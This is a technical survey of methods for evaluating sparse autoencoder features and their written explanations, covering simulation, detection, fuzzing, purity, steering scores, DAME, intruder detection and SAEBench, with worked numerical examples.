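### From one feature to the whole dictionary

A dictionary can consist entirely of interpretable features and still describe a model poorly. Bussmann and colleagues give the example of an SAE with separate features for commas, periods and question marks. Each feature is easy to understand, but the dictionary has no feature for punctuation in general, even though the model might use one.

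Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, ask what a dictionary should be like as a whole. They want its features to serve as the basic units of explanation, so that someone can say which concepts led to a particular output. Words in the prompt are poor units for this. If an answer depends on the word "Socrates" in a logical argument, the model may be responding to the name, to the fact that it is a person, or to its place in the argument. Zhang and Wang propose five criteria for better units:

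| Criterion | Requirement | Common measure |
|---|---|---|
| Non-redundancy | No two features stand for the same concept | Similarity of decoder directions |
| Completeness | Every concept has a feature | Reconstruction accuracy |
| Monosemanticity | No feature stands for several concepts | Scores based on explanations |
| No dead units | Every feature is used | How often each feature is active |
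| Few active units per input | A person can read the list of active features | L0 |

The first four criteria follow from an ideal in which features and concepts match one to one. The limit on active units comes instead from how much a person can understand. A dictionary could match concepts perfectly and still activate a thousand features on one token, which is too many for anyone to make sense of.

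Zhang and Wang call the criteria necessary but not sufficient for causal explanations, because later layers may not use a feature in a given context. Some of the measures also only approximate the criteria. Reconstruction accuracy, for example, measures how much of the activations the SAE reproduces, so it barely drops when the SAE misses a rare or weak concept. Scores for single features also have to be combined into one score for the dictionary. A plain average gives equal weight to features that dominate many activations and features that barely contribute, so Zhang and Wang propose a score that takes dominance into account.

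### Is "dog" one concept or many?

The criteria compare features with a list of concepts, so the result depends on how specific those concepts are. Suppose every dog in a collection of texts is either a poodle or a terrier. The table compares three possible dictionaries with three lists of concepts.

| Features | List: dog | List: poodle, terrier | List: dog, poodle, terrier |
|---|---|---|---|
| dog | Meets the criteria | Not monosemantic | Incomplete |
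| poodle, terrier | Redundant | Meets the criteria | Incomplete |
| dog, poodle, terrier | Redundant | Redundant, and "dog" is not monosemantic | Meets the criteria, but every dog activates two features |

No dictionary counts as monosemantic for every list of concepts, so Zhang and Wang define monosemanticity only for a set of concepts at a stated level of detail. They describe the same problem in terms of dictionary size. An SAE with fewer features than concepts must leave out or combine some concepts, and one with more features than concepts must have dead or duplicate features.

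One could argue for the longest list, because poodles are dogs and a model may need both facts. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026) treats such concepts as nested sets, so every text that activates "poodle" should also activate "dog". But the list could continue to toy poodles, white toy poodles and individual animals, with each level adding another active feature.

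Real features raise the same question. In an SAE with 4,096 features, Peng and colleagues found one that responds both to questions about data transformation and to a question about the robots in the Transformers films. They call it polysemantic, and their largest SAE has separate features for the films and for electrical transformers. But someone interested in spelling could reasonably say the smaller SAE's feature represents one concept, the word "transform" and its relatives.

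Two features can represent different concepts when judged by what activates them, yet look like duplicates when judged by their effects. In a second example, Zhang and Wang found two features in an SAE for Pythia-160M, one active on "the" and the other on possessives such as "whose". The two were rarely active together, but their decoder directions had a similarity of 0.74, and adding either direction to the model changed its predictions in nearly the same way on a small set of prompts.

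### No list of true concepts

There is no agreed list of the concepts a language model uses, though one would settle most of these questions. As Makelov and colleagues observe, researchers train SAEs because they don't know the true features, so every measure of success is indirect.

Makelov and colleagues' solution was to write a list for one narrow task. They had GPT-2 complete sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a book to". They described each sentence by the repeated name, the other name and which of the two comes first. For each value of these attributes, they averaged the model's activations and subtracted the overall average, which gave a dictionary with known meanings. They could edit the order of the names inside GPT-2 with either this dictionary or SAEs trained on the task, but they had to change more features with the SAEs. The order has only two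 possible values, but the SAEs tended to spread it over many features without a clear interpretation.

Makelov and colleagues acknowledge that a handwritten list could make an SAE look worse than it is if the SAE divides the task into different but equally useful concepts. They reduce this risk by also testing whether a few features are enough to change the model's answer, whatever those features mean. That test measures control, which may be possible even with features nobody can interpret.

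Zhang and Wang are more hopeful. They think researchers could infer the true list of concepts from an SAE if the number of features were close to the true number of concepts and if people could check concepts at that level of detail. Both conditions are hard to confirm. The first is close to circular, since the most direct way to count a model's concepts would be to have the list already.

Even a correct list of features may not settle which direction each one has. Peng and colleagues, who argue that a single list of atomic features may exist, show that when one concept implies another, several sets of directions can be equally good. Suppose "dog" has the direction (1, 0) and "poodle" has (0, 1). A text about a poodle contains both concepts, and if their strengths are 2 and 1, its activation is (2, 1). Another dictionary could use (−0.5, 1) for "poodle" and raise the strength of "dog" to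 2.5, which also gives (2, 1). Both "poodle" features are active on exactly the same texts, so the same explanation of what activates them would fit both. But steering with the second one would also push the model away from "dog".

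## Scores that test a written explanation

Most evaluations test an explanation by having a language model use it to predict where the feature is active. More accurate predictions give a higher autointerpretability score. The score depends heavily on the details of the test, because the same explanation can pass on one set of passages and fail on another.

### The pipeline step by step

Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, built an open-source version of the pipeline. It works as follows:

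1. The language model and the SAE process a large body of text (here 10 million tokens), and the software records where each feature is active.
2. For each feature, the software collects passages that activate it. The explainer gets 40 passages of 32 tokens each.
3. The explainer, Llama 3.1 70B, sees these passages with the active tokens marked and their strengths listed, and writes a short explanation.
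4. The scorer reads the explanation and predicts the feature's behavior on other passages. In their main comparisons, 100 of these activated the feature and 100 did not.
5. The software compares the predictions with the recorded strengths.

The passages in step 4 must be new, because otherwise an explanation could score well by listing words from the passages in step 3. The scorer has no access to the SAE, so the explanation should be its only source of information about the feature. But Chen (2026) found in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* that the way the software builds the test passages can also give away answers.

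Suppose a feature is active on the word "lighthouse" and, more weakly, on related words next to it. The explainer writes "mentions of lighthouses". Researchers can test this explanation in several ways.

### Simulation

The pipeline comes from the OpenAI paper *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (Bills, Cammarata and colleagues, 2023), which studied neurons, not SAE features. According to *The Importance of Prompt Tuning for Automated Neuron Explanations* (Lee, Oikarinen and colleagues, 2023), Bills and colleagues ran 60,000 excerpts of 64 tokens each through GPT-2 XL and showed GPT-4 the five excerpts where a given neuron's output peaked highest. GPT-4 wrote an explanation, then used it to predict the neuron's output on every token of other excerpts.

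This test is called simulation. Its score is the correlation between true and predicted strengths. If a_t is the true strength on token t and p_t the predicted strength, and ā and p̄ are their averages, the score is

r = Σ(a_t − ā)(p_t − p̄) / √(Σ(a_t − ā)² × Σ(p_t − p̄)²),

where the sums run over all tokens in all test passages. A perfect prediction scores 1, and an uninformative one scores about 0.

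For the lighthouse feature, take the single passage "the old lighthouse keeper slept":

| | the | old | lighthouse | keeper | slept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True strength | 0 | 0 | 8 | 4 | 0 |
| Predicted strength | 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 |

The averages are 2.4 and 2. The numerator is 56 and the denominator is √(51.2 × 80) = 64, so the score is 0.875. The scorer missed "keeper" but still did well because it found the strongest token. Doubling every prediction would not change the score, since correlation does not depend on scale.

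Bills and colleagues applied the method to all 307,200 MLP neurons in GPT-2 XL. OpenAI's summary of the work reports that just over 1,000 neurons had explanations scoring at least 0.8, while the vast majority of explanations scored poorly. Even high scores did not guarantee accuracy. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) treated each explanation as a claim that the neuron is active on all texts that refer to a concept and on no others. By this stricter standard, even the explanations GPT-4 was most confident about had high error rates.

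### Detection and fuzzing

Simulation takes a lot of compute because the scorer has to predict how strongly the feature activates on every token. Paulo and colleagues argue that whether an SAE feature is active matters more than exactly how strongly, because it is inactive on nearly all text. They therefore treat an explanation as a classifier that separates active from inactive passages.

In detection, the scorer reads whole passages and says for each one whether it activates the feature. One common score is balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracy on active passages (positives) and on inactive ones (negatives):

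balanced accuracy = ½ × (positives right / all positives + negatives right / all negatives).

Suppose the scorer reads "mentions of lighthouses" and judges 10 positives and 10 negatives. It gets 8 positives right and misses two passages from a keeper's diary that never mentions the lighthouse. It gets 9 negatives right but wrongly accepts a passage about a restaurant called The Lighthouse. The balanced accuracy is ½ × (0.8 + 0.9) = 0.85, and guessing would give 0.5. Ordinary accuracy is also 0.85 in this example, but it misleads when the groups differ in size. With 10 positives and 990 negatives, a scorer that always answers "inactive" has an accuracy of 99% and a balanced accuracy of 0.5.

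An explanation with a balanced accuracy of 0.85 can still be a poor guide to ordinary text. For example, a scorer using the explanation might accept 80% of the passages that activate the feature and 10% of those that don't. If those rates hold on ordinary text and the feature is active in one passage in 1,000, then in 100,000 passages the scorer correctly accepts 80 of the 100 positives and wrongly accepts 9,990 of the 99,900 negatives. Fewer than 1% of the passages it accepts activate the feature.

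Fuzzing tests an explanation on individual tokens. The scorer sees passages in which some tokens are marked and says whether the marks fit the explanation. In the passage above, a mark on "lighthouse" would fit, but a mark on "slept" would not. The score can again be balanced accuracy. Some versions put the wrong marks in passages that activate the feature, and others put them in passages that don't.

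Detection and fuzzing can give the same explanation very different scores. For one feature that Paulo and colleagues studied, the explanation described verbs that connect a subject with further details, usually in formal or descriptive writing. It scored 0.90 on fuzzing because the scorer recognized marked words like "is" as linking verbs. It scored only 0.43 on detection because such verbs occur in almost any passage, so the scorer could not identify which passages activated the feature. Another explanation, about web addresses containing query parameters, scored 0.97 on fuzzing but 0.19 on simulation, because the scorer could recognize a marked web address but could not predict which parts of it activated the feature.

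Paulo and colleagues also tried two tests that don't use yes-or-no answers. Embedding scoring turns the explanation and each passage into vectors and checks whether active passages are more similar to the explanation than inactive ones. Surprisal scoring checks whether the explanation makes active passages easier for a language model to predict. The table gives the tests' rank correlations with simulation and with human ratings of how well 81 explanations fitted particular passages. The costs are estimates for 100,000 features, using Llama 3.1 70B for the first three tests.

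| Test | Correlation with simulation | Correlation with human ratings | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | 1 | 0.60 | $3,600 |
| Fuzzing | 0.75 | 0.69 | $676 |
| Detection | 0.44 | 0.59 | $588 |
| Embedding | 0.28 | 0.32 | $50 |
| Surprisal | 0.15 | 0.34 | not given |

Fuzzing scores agree best with simulation scores and human judgments, and fuzzing costs about a fifth as much as simulation. However, van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026), in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, found that fuzzing scores were unreliable when they repeated the test under slightly different conditions. Some studies, including theirs, replace balanced accuracy with the probability that the scorer ranks a random positive example above a random negative one, so a "detection score" can be a different measure in different papers.

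### Purity

Purity, one of four scores introduced in *FADE* (Puri, Jain and colleagues, 2025), measures how many of the passages that strongly activate a feature contain the concept in its explanation. Simulation, detection and fuzzing work in the other direction, using the explanation to predict where the feature is active.

A language model rates each passage 0 if the concept is absent, 1 if it is partly present and 2 if it is clearly present. The method discards passages rated 1 and orders the rest by the feature's strength. Purity is the average precision of this list:

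purity = Σ_j (r_j − r_{j−1}) × p_j.

Here p_j is the share of the top j passages that contain the concept, and r_j is the share of all concept passages that appear in the top j.

Suppose the lighthouse feature's list contains five passages, whose topics from strongest to weakest are: lighthouses, lighthouses, a harbor master, lighthouses, a recipe. The lighthouse passages are in positions 1, 2 and 4, where the precision is 1, 1 and ¾. The average of these three values is the purity, 0.92. A random order would give a purity of roughly the share of passages that contain the concept, so the chance level varies with that share, unlike the chance level of balanced accuracy, which is fixed at 0.5.

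Responsiveness, another of the four scores, uses the same ratings but compares passages in pairs, one with the concept and one without. In 5 of the 6 pairs, the passage with the concept activates the feature more strongly, so responsiveness is 2 × 5/6 − 1 = 0.67. The third score, clarity, tests whether a language model can use the explanation to write new passages that activate the feature. For a feature that responds to having something "under one's belt", the explanation "belt" had high purity and responsiveness but low clarity, because most new sentences about belts would not contain the idiom.

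Puri and colleagues found that simulation scores can fail to detect impurity. In a sample of published explanations for neurons in Llama 3.1 8B, the 10% with the highest simulation scores had only slightly higher clarity and responsiveness than the rest, and lower purity.

A feature can have high purity without being monosemantic. If a feature responds to both lighthouses and tax law, the explanation "lighthouses" has low purity, but "lighthouses or tax law" can have a purity of 1. Puri and colleagues accept this because they want to measure whether the explanation is complete. Zhang and Wang object that researchers often use such scores as evidence of monosemanticity, and that long explanations raise the scores of features with several meanings that are easy to list.

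### How the choice of passages decides the result

A feature can look easier to interpret than it is when judged only by the passages that activate it most strongly, because these often share an obvious theme that weaker ones may not fit. Paulo and colleagues found a feature for which the explainer, shown only the strongest passages, described "the concept of a buffer". When given passages from the whole range of activation strengths, it also mentioned "buff" and the television character Buffy. On test passages from the whole range, the narrower explanation scored 0.74 on detection and the broader one 0.93, a difference that a test with only strong passages would have hidden.

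Showing the explainer passages that activate a feature more weakly can also make the explanation worse, although sampling from the whole range gave better scores on average. Another feature responded to food, especially leftovers. An explanation based on the strongest passages captured this theme and scored 0.89 on detection. An explanation based on the whole range was a vague sentence about prepositions, articles and words for quantity, and it scored 0.54.

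Random text has the opposite problem, because it may contain no positives. If a feature is active on 0.01% of tokens, the probability that 1,000 random tokens include none that activate it is 0.9999^1000, or about 90%. A scorer that always answers "inactive" then has perfect accuracy, regardless of the explanation. Balanced accuracy is undefined in this case, because calculating it requires dividing by the number of positives, which is zero. For features that are active almost everywhere, random text contains too few negatives to expose false positives.

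The usual solution is to search a large body of text for positives. A feature active on 0.01% of tokens should have about 1,000 positives in 10 million tokens, but many features are rarer. Paulo and colleagues found that 15% of the features in a 131,000-feature SAE for Gemma 2 9B were never active in their 10 million tokens. An average score for that SAE therefore leaves out its rarest features. The missing share fell to 1% with text closer to the SAE's training data.

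The choice of negatives matters just as much, because an explanation that is too broad can still get a perfect score if the negatives are unrelated to it. Suppose the explainer had described the lighthouse feature as "the sea and the coast". If the negatives are random passages about football, cooking and tax, the scorer rejects them all and accepts every passage about a lighthouse, so the score is 1. If the negatives are about harbors, ships and beaches, the scorer may wrongly accept 9 out of 10, and the score falls to ½ × (1 + 0.1) = 0.55.

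Zhang and Wang describe a case from Gao and colleagues in which the explanation "stop" scored well on simulation, although the feature responded only to phrases like "don't stop" and "can't stop". Random negatives rarely contain the word "stop", so testing on them cannot reveal whether the words before it matter. The problem gets worse as SAEs grow and features become more specific.

Paulo and colleagues suggest taking negative examples from passages that activate features with similar decoder directions. They cite earlier work in which a significant fraction of explanations could not distinguish a feature from its close neighbors. They used random negatives for their own scores, which probably overstate how precise the explanations are as a result.

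### Scoring a feature's effect on the output

An explanation of what activates a feature may reveal little about what the feature does. OpenAI gives the example of a neuron that is active on periods. The neuron could signal that the next word needs a capital letter, or it could count sentences.

Bills and colleagues tried to check this by replacing a neuron's real output with GPT-4's predictions and measuring how much GPT-2's next-token probabilities changed. According to Zhang and Wang, the results supported using simulation scores as a rough guide to causal importance. By contrast, *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* tested whether changing a neuron changed how GPT-2 used the concept in the explanation, and found little or no effect. Predictions can be close enough to keep the model running normally even if the neuron does not contribute the concept named in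 the explanation.

Later tests steer the feature and score the text that the model then writes. Puri and colleagues call their version faithfulness. A language model judges what share of the outputs contain the concept at several steering strengths. If R_0 is the share with the feature set to zero and R_max the highest share at any strength, then

faithfulness = max(R_max − R_0, 0) / (1 − R_0).

If 10% of outputs mention lighthouses when the feature is set to zero and 55% do at the best strength, faithfulness is (0.55 − 0.10) / (1 − 0.10) = 0.5. The score depends only on whether the concept appears, so a model that repeats "lighthouse" endlessly could score 1.

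Paulo and colleagues measure how much easier it is to guess the explanation from steered text than from ordinary text. If z is the explanation, their intervention score is the average of

log p(z | steered text) − log p(z | ordinary text),

where p is the probability that the scorer gives to the explanation after reading the text. If steering raises this probability from 0.005 to 0.02, the difference is ln 4, or about 1.39. Very strong steering can force almost any feature to produce an obvious pattern, so they compare features only when steering changes the model's next-token probabilities by the same average amount.

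Intervention scoring can identify interpretable features that input-based tests miss. One feature in Gemma 2 9B made the model write words about reputation, but the explanation based on its inputs scored only 0.6 on detection. Across the features tested, those with lower fuzzing scores tended to have slightly higher intervention scores. A low detection or fuzzing score may therefore mean that the explainer described the feature's inputs when it should have described its effect on the output.

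### Connecting input and output

Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Input to Output*, developed an AI agent that explains a feature's input, its output, and the connection between them. Their example is a feature that is active on words like "cat" and "kitten" and makes words like "cute" and "lovely" more likely. The input explanation is "cats", the output explanation is "affectionate words", and the connection is that the feature turns mentions of cats into affectionate language.

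The agent, called DAFI, writes all three descriptions, tests them, and revises those that fail, for up to 10 rounds. Each description has its own score:

- The input score uses two kinds of prompts that a language model writes from the description. Some should activate the feature, and others are close in meaning but should not. The score is the harmonic mean of the two success rates, which is low if either is low. Rates of 0.9 and 0.6 give 2 × 0.9 × 0.6 / 1.5 = 0.72.
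- The output score looks at which tokens become more or less likely when someone raises the feature's strength. It is the share of the total increase that the description covers, minus a penalty for tokens that it covers but that became less likely.
- The functional score is a rating from 1 to 5, given by a language model, of how well the evidence supports the described connection.

Suppose raising the cat feature increases the model's scores for "cute" by 3, "lovely" by 2 and "table" by 1, and lowers its score for "fierce" by 1.5. The description "affectionate words" covers "cute" and "lovely", which account for 5 of the 6 points of increase, so its output score is 0.83. The description "words for an animal's character" covers those two words but also "fierce", so it loses 1.5 / 6 and its output score is 0.58.

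On 100 features from Gemma Scope SAEs, DAFI had an average input score of 91.4%, compared with 78.3% for SAGE, an earlier agent that explains only inputs. Its output score was 66.7%, compared with 27.8% for an earlier method that describes the output in a single step. DAFI revises its descriptions using the same scores on which they are evaluated, so some of its advantage may come from optimizing for those scores. It also uses about 760,000 tokens per feature, which makes it impractical for a dictionary of millions of features.

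The functional score depends on a language model's judgments, but human ratings largely agreed with it. Two researchers rated the connections for 40 features without seeing the scores, and their ratings had rank correlations of 0.81 and 0.78 with the scores. A second language model's judgments of whether a connection passed matched the first's in 80.4% of cases.

In 70.7% of the features for which DAFI had reliable descriptions of both ends, the two descriptions did not mean the same thing. A single label would be wrong or incomplete for these features, even if it scored perfectly on detection.

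DAFI's input score can miss some of what a feature responds to, because it tests only prompts that the description suggests. For a feature that responds to both lighthouses and tax law, the description "lighthouses" could score perfectly, because the test would include prompts about lighthouses and perhaps harbors, but none about tax law. Detection can catch this mistake because its positive examples come from text that activated the feature. Clarity has the same limitation as DAFI's input score.

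### DAME and the most dominant features

To keep minor features from counting as much as major ones in a dictionary's overall score, Zhang and Wang measure the dominance of a feature on a token, which is its share of the total strength in the code:

ρ_i(x) = |z_i| / Σ_j |z_j|.

If three features are active on a token with strengths 6, 3 and 1, their dominance is 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. A feature's mean dominance is its average over all tokens, including those where it is inactive. In the median SAE examined, the ten most frequently active features accounted for 7.8% of the total strength, although the dictionaries contained thousands of features. In some SAEs, a single feature accounted for as much as 60%.

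Dominance-Aware Monosemanticity Evaluation (DAME) ranks features by mean dominance, splits them into quarters and tests 20 features from each. The explainer sees 20 passages that strongly activate a feature, but not the activation strengths, and may write at most 15 words, which makes it harder to list several meanings. The scorer then reads the explanation and ranks three new passages by how strongly they activate the feature. One activates it strongly, one moderately, and one weakly or not at all. A feature's score is the share of 20 such rankings that are entirely correct, and guessing would give about 17%.

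Ranking tests whether an explanation captures how strongly a feature activates, which yes-or-no questions don't test. Zhang and Wang built 80 artificial features and wrote two explanations for each, a correct one and one that swapped the strong and moderate cases. DAME scored the correct explanation higher for all 80 features. Tests similar to detection and fuzzing scored it higher for at most 22, because both explanations described the feature as active in the same cases.

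DAME can report each quarter separately or combine the features into one score that weights each feature in proportion to its mean dominance. Suppose three features have mean dominance of 6%, 1% and 1%, and scores of 0.5, 0.8 and 0.8. The plain average of the scores is 0.70, but the weighted average is (6 × 0.5 + 0.8 + 0.8) / 8 = 0.575.

Zhang and Wang tested more than 28,000 features from over 600 SAEs. The most dominant quarter of features scored 61.8% on average, compared with 64.1% for the rest, and scored lower than the rest in 65.2% of SAEs. The table shows the results by SAE type. Gated SAEs compute separately whether a feature is active and how strongly, and P-annealing gradually changes the sparsity penalty during training.

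| SAE type | Most dominant quarter | Least dominant quarter | Most dominant quarter minus all others |
|---|---|---|---|
| BatchTopK | 61.5% | 69.9% | −5.9 points |
| TopK | 59.2% | 64.6% | −5.1 |
| Matryoshka | 61.6% | 66.5% | −4.0 |
| P-annealing | 67.1% | 72.3% | −3.2 |
| ReLU | 60.5% | 62.1% | −1.1 |
| JumpReLU | 58.7% | 58.0% | +1.1 |
| Gated | 60.8% | 60.6% | +1.7 |

The JumpReLU and gated SAEs may be exceptions because they were not very sparse. The median gated SAE had more active features per token than the activation had dimensions, so no feature could dominate much. In synthetic data, where sparsity was better controlled, the most dominant features were significantly less monosemantic in all 15 JumpReLU SAEs but in only 3 of the 15 gated SAEs.

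The overall gap of 2.3 points is small, and many dominant features are as interpretable as any others. But the gap persisted when Zhang and Wang allowed longer explanations, compared features that were active equally often, and used another explainer and scorer. It is also a problem for anyone who wants to explain a model's output, because dominant features appear in so many explanations. However, dominance measures a feature's share of the code, and a feature with a large share may still have little effect on the output.

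DAME still has some sampling problems. Its explainer receives only strong examples, so some explanations may be too narrow, as in the buffer case. It also excludes the rarest features, those active in fewer than 80 of the collected passages.

The most dominant features were also more redundant. Zhang and Wang counted two features as redundant if their decoder directions had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. In the median SAE, features in the most dominant quarter had 1.64 times as many redundant partners as the average active feature. In ReLU SAEs, about a quarter of the ten most dominant features had a redundant partner within the most dominant quarter.

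Redundant features sometimes respond to different text. In 21.5% of the pairs with similar decoder directions, the two features were active on largely separate tokens, like the pair for "the" and "whose" described earlier. Zhang and Wang call this feature sharding. An SAE might have one feature for color in descriptions of women and another for color at the start of a sentence, both adding the same direction to the activation. Each could have an accurate explanation and a high detection score, but someone who read those explanations to understand an output would see two unrelated contexts and could miss that the model was using color in both.

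## Tests with examples, labelled concepts and interventions

Simulation, detection and fuzzing all depend on a written explanation, but researchers can also test features without one. They can ask a judge to compare passages, look for features that match labelled concepts, or change a feature's strength and see how the model's output changes.

### Finding the odd passage out

Intruder detection is the test described earlier, in which a judge looks for the one passage in five that does not activate a feature. Chang and colleagues introduced it in 2009 for topic models, which group words by subject. They asked people which word in a list did not belong. Paulo and Belrose adapted the test to SAEs for SmolLM2 135M, a small open language model.

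Each passage has 32 tokens. In the four activating passages, marks show which tokens activate the feature. The intruder activates other features of the same SAE and has about as many marks, placed on random tokens. The four activating passages all come from the same decile, a tenth of the passages ranked by how strongly they activate the feature. A feature's score is the average accuracy across deciles, so weak activations count as much as strong ones.

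Paulo and Belrose judged the 56 features themselves, usually with 10 to 20 sets of passages for each. Their accuracy was 65% overall and 78% in the highest activation deciles. For about one feature in seven, it was below 30%, little better than the 20% expected from guessing. Accuracy was lower for weaker activations but still above chance, and for the most interpretable features it stayed above 75% even in the lowest deciles.

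Claude 3.5 Sonnet then judged the same features. Its scores had a rank correlation of 0.85 with the human scores, although they were usually lower. Paulo and Belrose welcome the lower scores because they suggest Claude was not relying on patterns people cannot see. On 40 features, the two human judges' scores correlated at 0.87 with each other, and Claude's correlated at 0.86 with one judge's and 0.69 with the other's. These figures support using a strong language model as the judge, but they come from two people, a few dozen features and one small model.

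A feature can do well on this test without being monosemantic. Suppose a feature responds equally often to lighthouses and tax law, and the intruder is about cooking. The four activating passages all share a topic with probability 2/16 and split two and two with probability 6/16. In both cases, cooking is the only topic that appears once, so the judge finds the intruder. The passages split three and one with probability 8/16, and the judge must then guess between the two passages whose topics appear once. Expected accuracy is 2/16 + 6/16 + ½ × 8/16 = 75%, well above the human average in the real test.

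Paulo and Belrose also tried a version in which all five passages activate the feature, but one comes from a different activation decile. If a feature simply indicated whether one concept was present, strong and weak passages should look alike and accuracy should be near 20%. When the odd passage came from the lowest decile and the rest from the highest, Llama 3.1 70B found it 51% of the time, so most features can't be both monosemantic and purely on-or-off. Llama found a strong passage among weak ones only about 13% of the time, which is worse than guessing. Most features therefore don't seem to measure a concept's intensity on a simple scale either, because the two tasks should then be equally easy.

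### Comparing passages by their embeddings

Intruder detection needs a capable language model. Paulo and Belrose therefore tested a cheaper method, example embedding scoring, which uses a model with only 22 million parameters to turn each passage into a vector. It then computes, for a new passage,

Δ = average similarity to activating passages − average similarity to non-activating passages.

If a new passage has cosine similarities of 0.5 and 0.4 to two activating passages, and 0.3 and 0.2 to two non-activating ones, Δ is 0.45 − 0.25 = 0.20. The feature's score measures how well Δ separates new activating passages from new non-activating ones, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation. Most scores were close to 0.5, and even the highest decile reached only 0.64 to 0.70.

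The table compares four methods with human accuracy at intruder detection on the same 56 features.

| Method | Needs an explanation | Correlation with human judges |
|---|---|---|
| Intruder detection by a language model | No | 0.84 |
| Fuzzing | Yes | 0.69 |
| Detection | Yes | 0.50 |
| Example embedding scoring | No | 0.48 |

Leaving out the explanation therefore does not ensure that a test's results match human judgments. The embedding model represents the passage as a whole, and its vectors probably do not reflect what the marks mean. Two passages that both activate an apostrophe feature may have nothing else in common, so their vectors need not be similar. The method is fast, but a correlation of 0.48 makes it unreliable for judging individual features.

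### Looking for a known concept

Comparing passages can show that a feature has a recognizable meaning, but not whether an SAE has a feature for a particular concept, such as positive sentiment. Sparse probing tests this with labelled text. It compares each feature's average strength on texts with and without the concept, keeps the k features with the largest differences, and trains a simple classifier, called a probe, on their strengths alone. If one feature averages 3.0 on positive reviews and 0.5 on negative ones, and another averages 1.2 and 1.0, the test with k = 1 keeps the first. High accuracy on new reviews then means a single feature tracks sentiment, even though the SAE was trained without the labels.

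Researchers can also start from a feature and look for the label that fits it best. Makelov and colleagues did this in their study of sentences about two people and a gift. They scored how well each label fit a feature with F1, the harmonic mean of precision (the share of texts activating the feature that have the labelled property) and recall (the share of texts with the property that activate the feature). Suppose 60 sentences repeat the name John, and a feature activates on 30 of them and on 10 other sentences. Precision is 0.75, recall is 0.5, and F1 is 0.6.

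Labels can also reveal that a concept is missing. Makelov and colleagues describe feature occlusion, in which an SAE learns only one of two concepts that matter for a task because the other contributes slightly less to the activation. The SAE may reconstruct activations almost as well without the missing concept, but a search for that concept will fail.

A labelled test can correct a feature's written explanation. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) describes a feature in an SAE for Gemma 2 9B whose written explanation was "names of researchers and scientific authors", but which identified Italian subjects almost perfectly, with an AUC of 0.989. AUC is the probability that a classifier ranks a random positive example above a random negative one.

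### The eight measures in SAEBench

*SAEBench* combines sparse probing with seven other measures, grouped into four capabilities.

| Capability | Measure | What it computes |
|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction | Loss recovered | How well the language model predicts text when reconstructions replace its activations |
| Interpretability | Automated interpretability | How accurately a language model picks out activating passages from an explanation |
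| Concept detection | Sparse probing | How well one, two or five features identify a labelled concept |
| Concept detection | Absorption | How much narrower features take over from the features for a word's first letter |
| Disentanglement | Unlearning | How far suppressing some features removes knowledge of dangerous biology but not other knowledge |
| Disentanglement | Spurious correlation removal (SCR) | How far removing a few features corrects a biased classifier |
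| Disentanglement | Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) | Whether removing one concept's features leaves classifiers for other concepts unharmed |
| Disentanglement | RAVEL | Whether an edit can change one fact about a person or place and leave others alone |

Loss recovered compares three prediction losses, where lower is better: H for the unchanged model, H_SAE with reconstructions and H_0 with the activations set to zero. It is

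(H_SAE − H_0) / (H − H_0).

With losses of 2.0, 2.4 and 10, the score is 7.6 / 8 = 0.95.

The interpretability measure resembles detection and is the only one of the eight that uses a written explanation. GPT-4o mini judges 14 passages, four that activate the feature and ten random ones. The score is plain accuracy, so a judge that always answered "inactive" would get 71%.

To measure absorption, researchers train a probe on the model's activations to find a direction for each initial letter. They then add up how much each active feature contributes to that direction. If the main features for S contribute 1 to the S direction for the word "short" and other features contribute 3, the absorption score for that word is 3 / (1 + 3) = 0.75.

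SCR starts with a classifier that learned to tell professors from nurses using biographies in which every professor was a man and every nurse a woman. Researchers set the features most related to gender to zero, usually 20 of them, and test the classifier on biographies in which gender and profession are not correlated. If this raises its accuracy from 60% to 78%, and a classifier trained on unbiased data gets 90%, the score is (78 − 60) / (90 − 60) = 0.6. TPP needs no biased data. If removing the features for "dentist" lowers the accuracy of the dentist probe by 25 percentage points and that of other professions' probes by an average of 3, the difference is 22 points.

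SCR and TPP set features to zero rather than steer with them, because removing a concept completely requires finding all the features that represent it. Steering can succeed with features that capture only part of the concept, since raising one strong feature may be enough to change the output.

### What reconstruction and sparsity had hidden

SAEBench trained more than 200 SAEs of seven types, with about 4,000 to 65,000 features each, on Gemma 2 2B and Pythia-160M. For L0 between 40 and 200 on Gemma 2 2B, Matryoshka SAEs had the best results on five of the eight measures: sparse probing, absorption, SCR, TPP and RAVEL. Developers of new SAE types had mostly looked for better reconstruction at the same L0, and by that standard Matryoshka SAEs were worse than TopK and BatchTopK SAEs.

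Dictionary size had a similarly mixed effect. Larger SAEs reconstructed activations better and had higher automated interpretability scores. But absorption got worse, slightly in Matryoshka SAEs and more in every other type, and SCR scores fell for most types. The SCR decline mostly remained when the researchers varied the number of removed features from 5 to 500, so it doesn't seem to be fully explained by the fact that removing 20 features affects a smaller share of a large dictionary. They suspect that large dictionaries split concepts across too many features. Looking only at single features would have missed the decline in SCR scores, because individual features were becoming easier to explain.

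No single L0 was best for every purpose. Lower values often helped people understand individual features, while higher values improved reconstruction, reduced absorption and raised TPP and RAVEL scores. The researchers suggest an L0 of 50 to 150 as a compromise. They also advise against combining the eight measures into one number, because the weights would be arbitrary.

Some of the measures work better than others. Most SAEs scored similarly on sparse probing, although all of them did better than single numbers from the residual stream. On Pythia-160M, Matryoshka SAEs lost their advantage in SCR. The researchers think such a small model may represent professions and demographic groups too weakly for the test to work, so a low score can be due to the language model as well as the SAE.

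### Concepts that nobody has labelled

Sparse probing in SAEBench covers 35 tasks, such as recognizing a profession, a language or a news topic. With one feature per task, it tests at most 35 features, or about 0.05% of a dictionary of 65,000. The quality of the other features doesn't affect the score. The test also leaves out unfamiliar concepts, which SAEs might be most useful for finding.

The results are still useful for comparing SAEs, because a training method that separates gender from profession seems unlikely to fail on every concept without a label. The benchmark cannot be used to check this assumption. Reconstruction and automated interpretability scores don't require labelled concepts, but they did not reveal the problems that tests with labelled concepts exposed.

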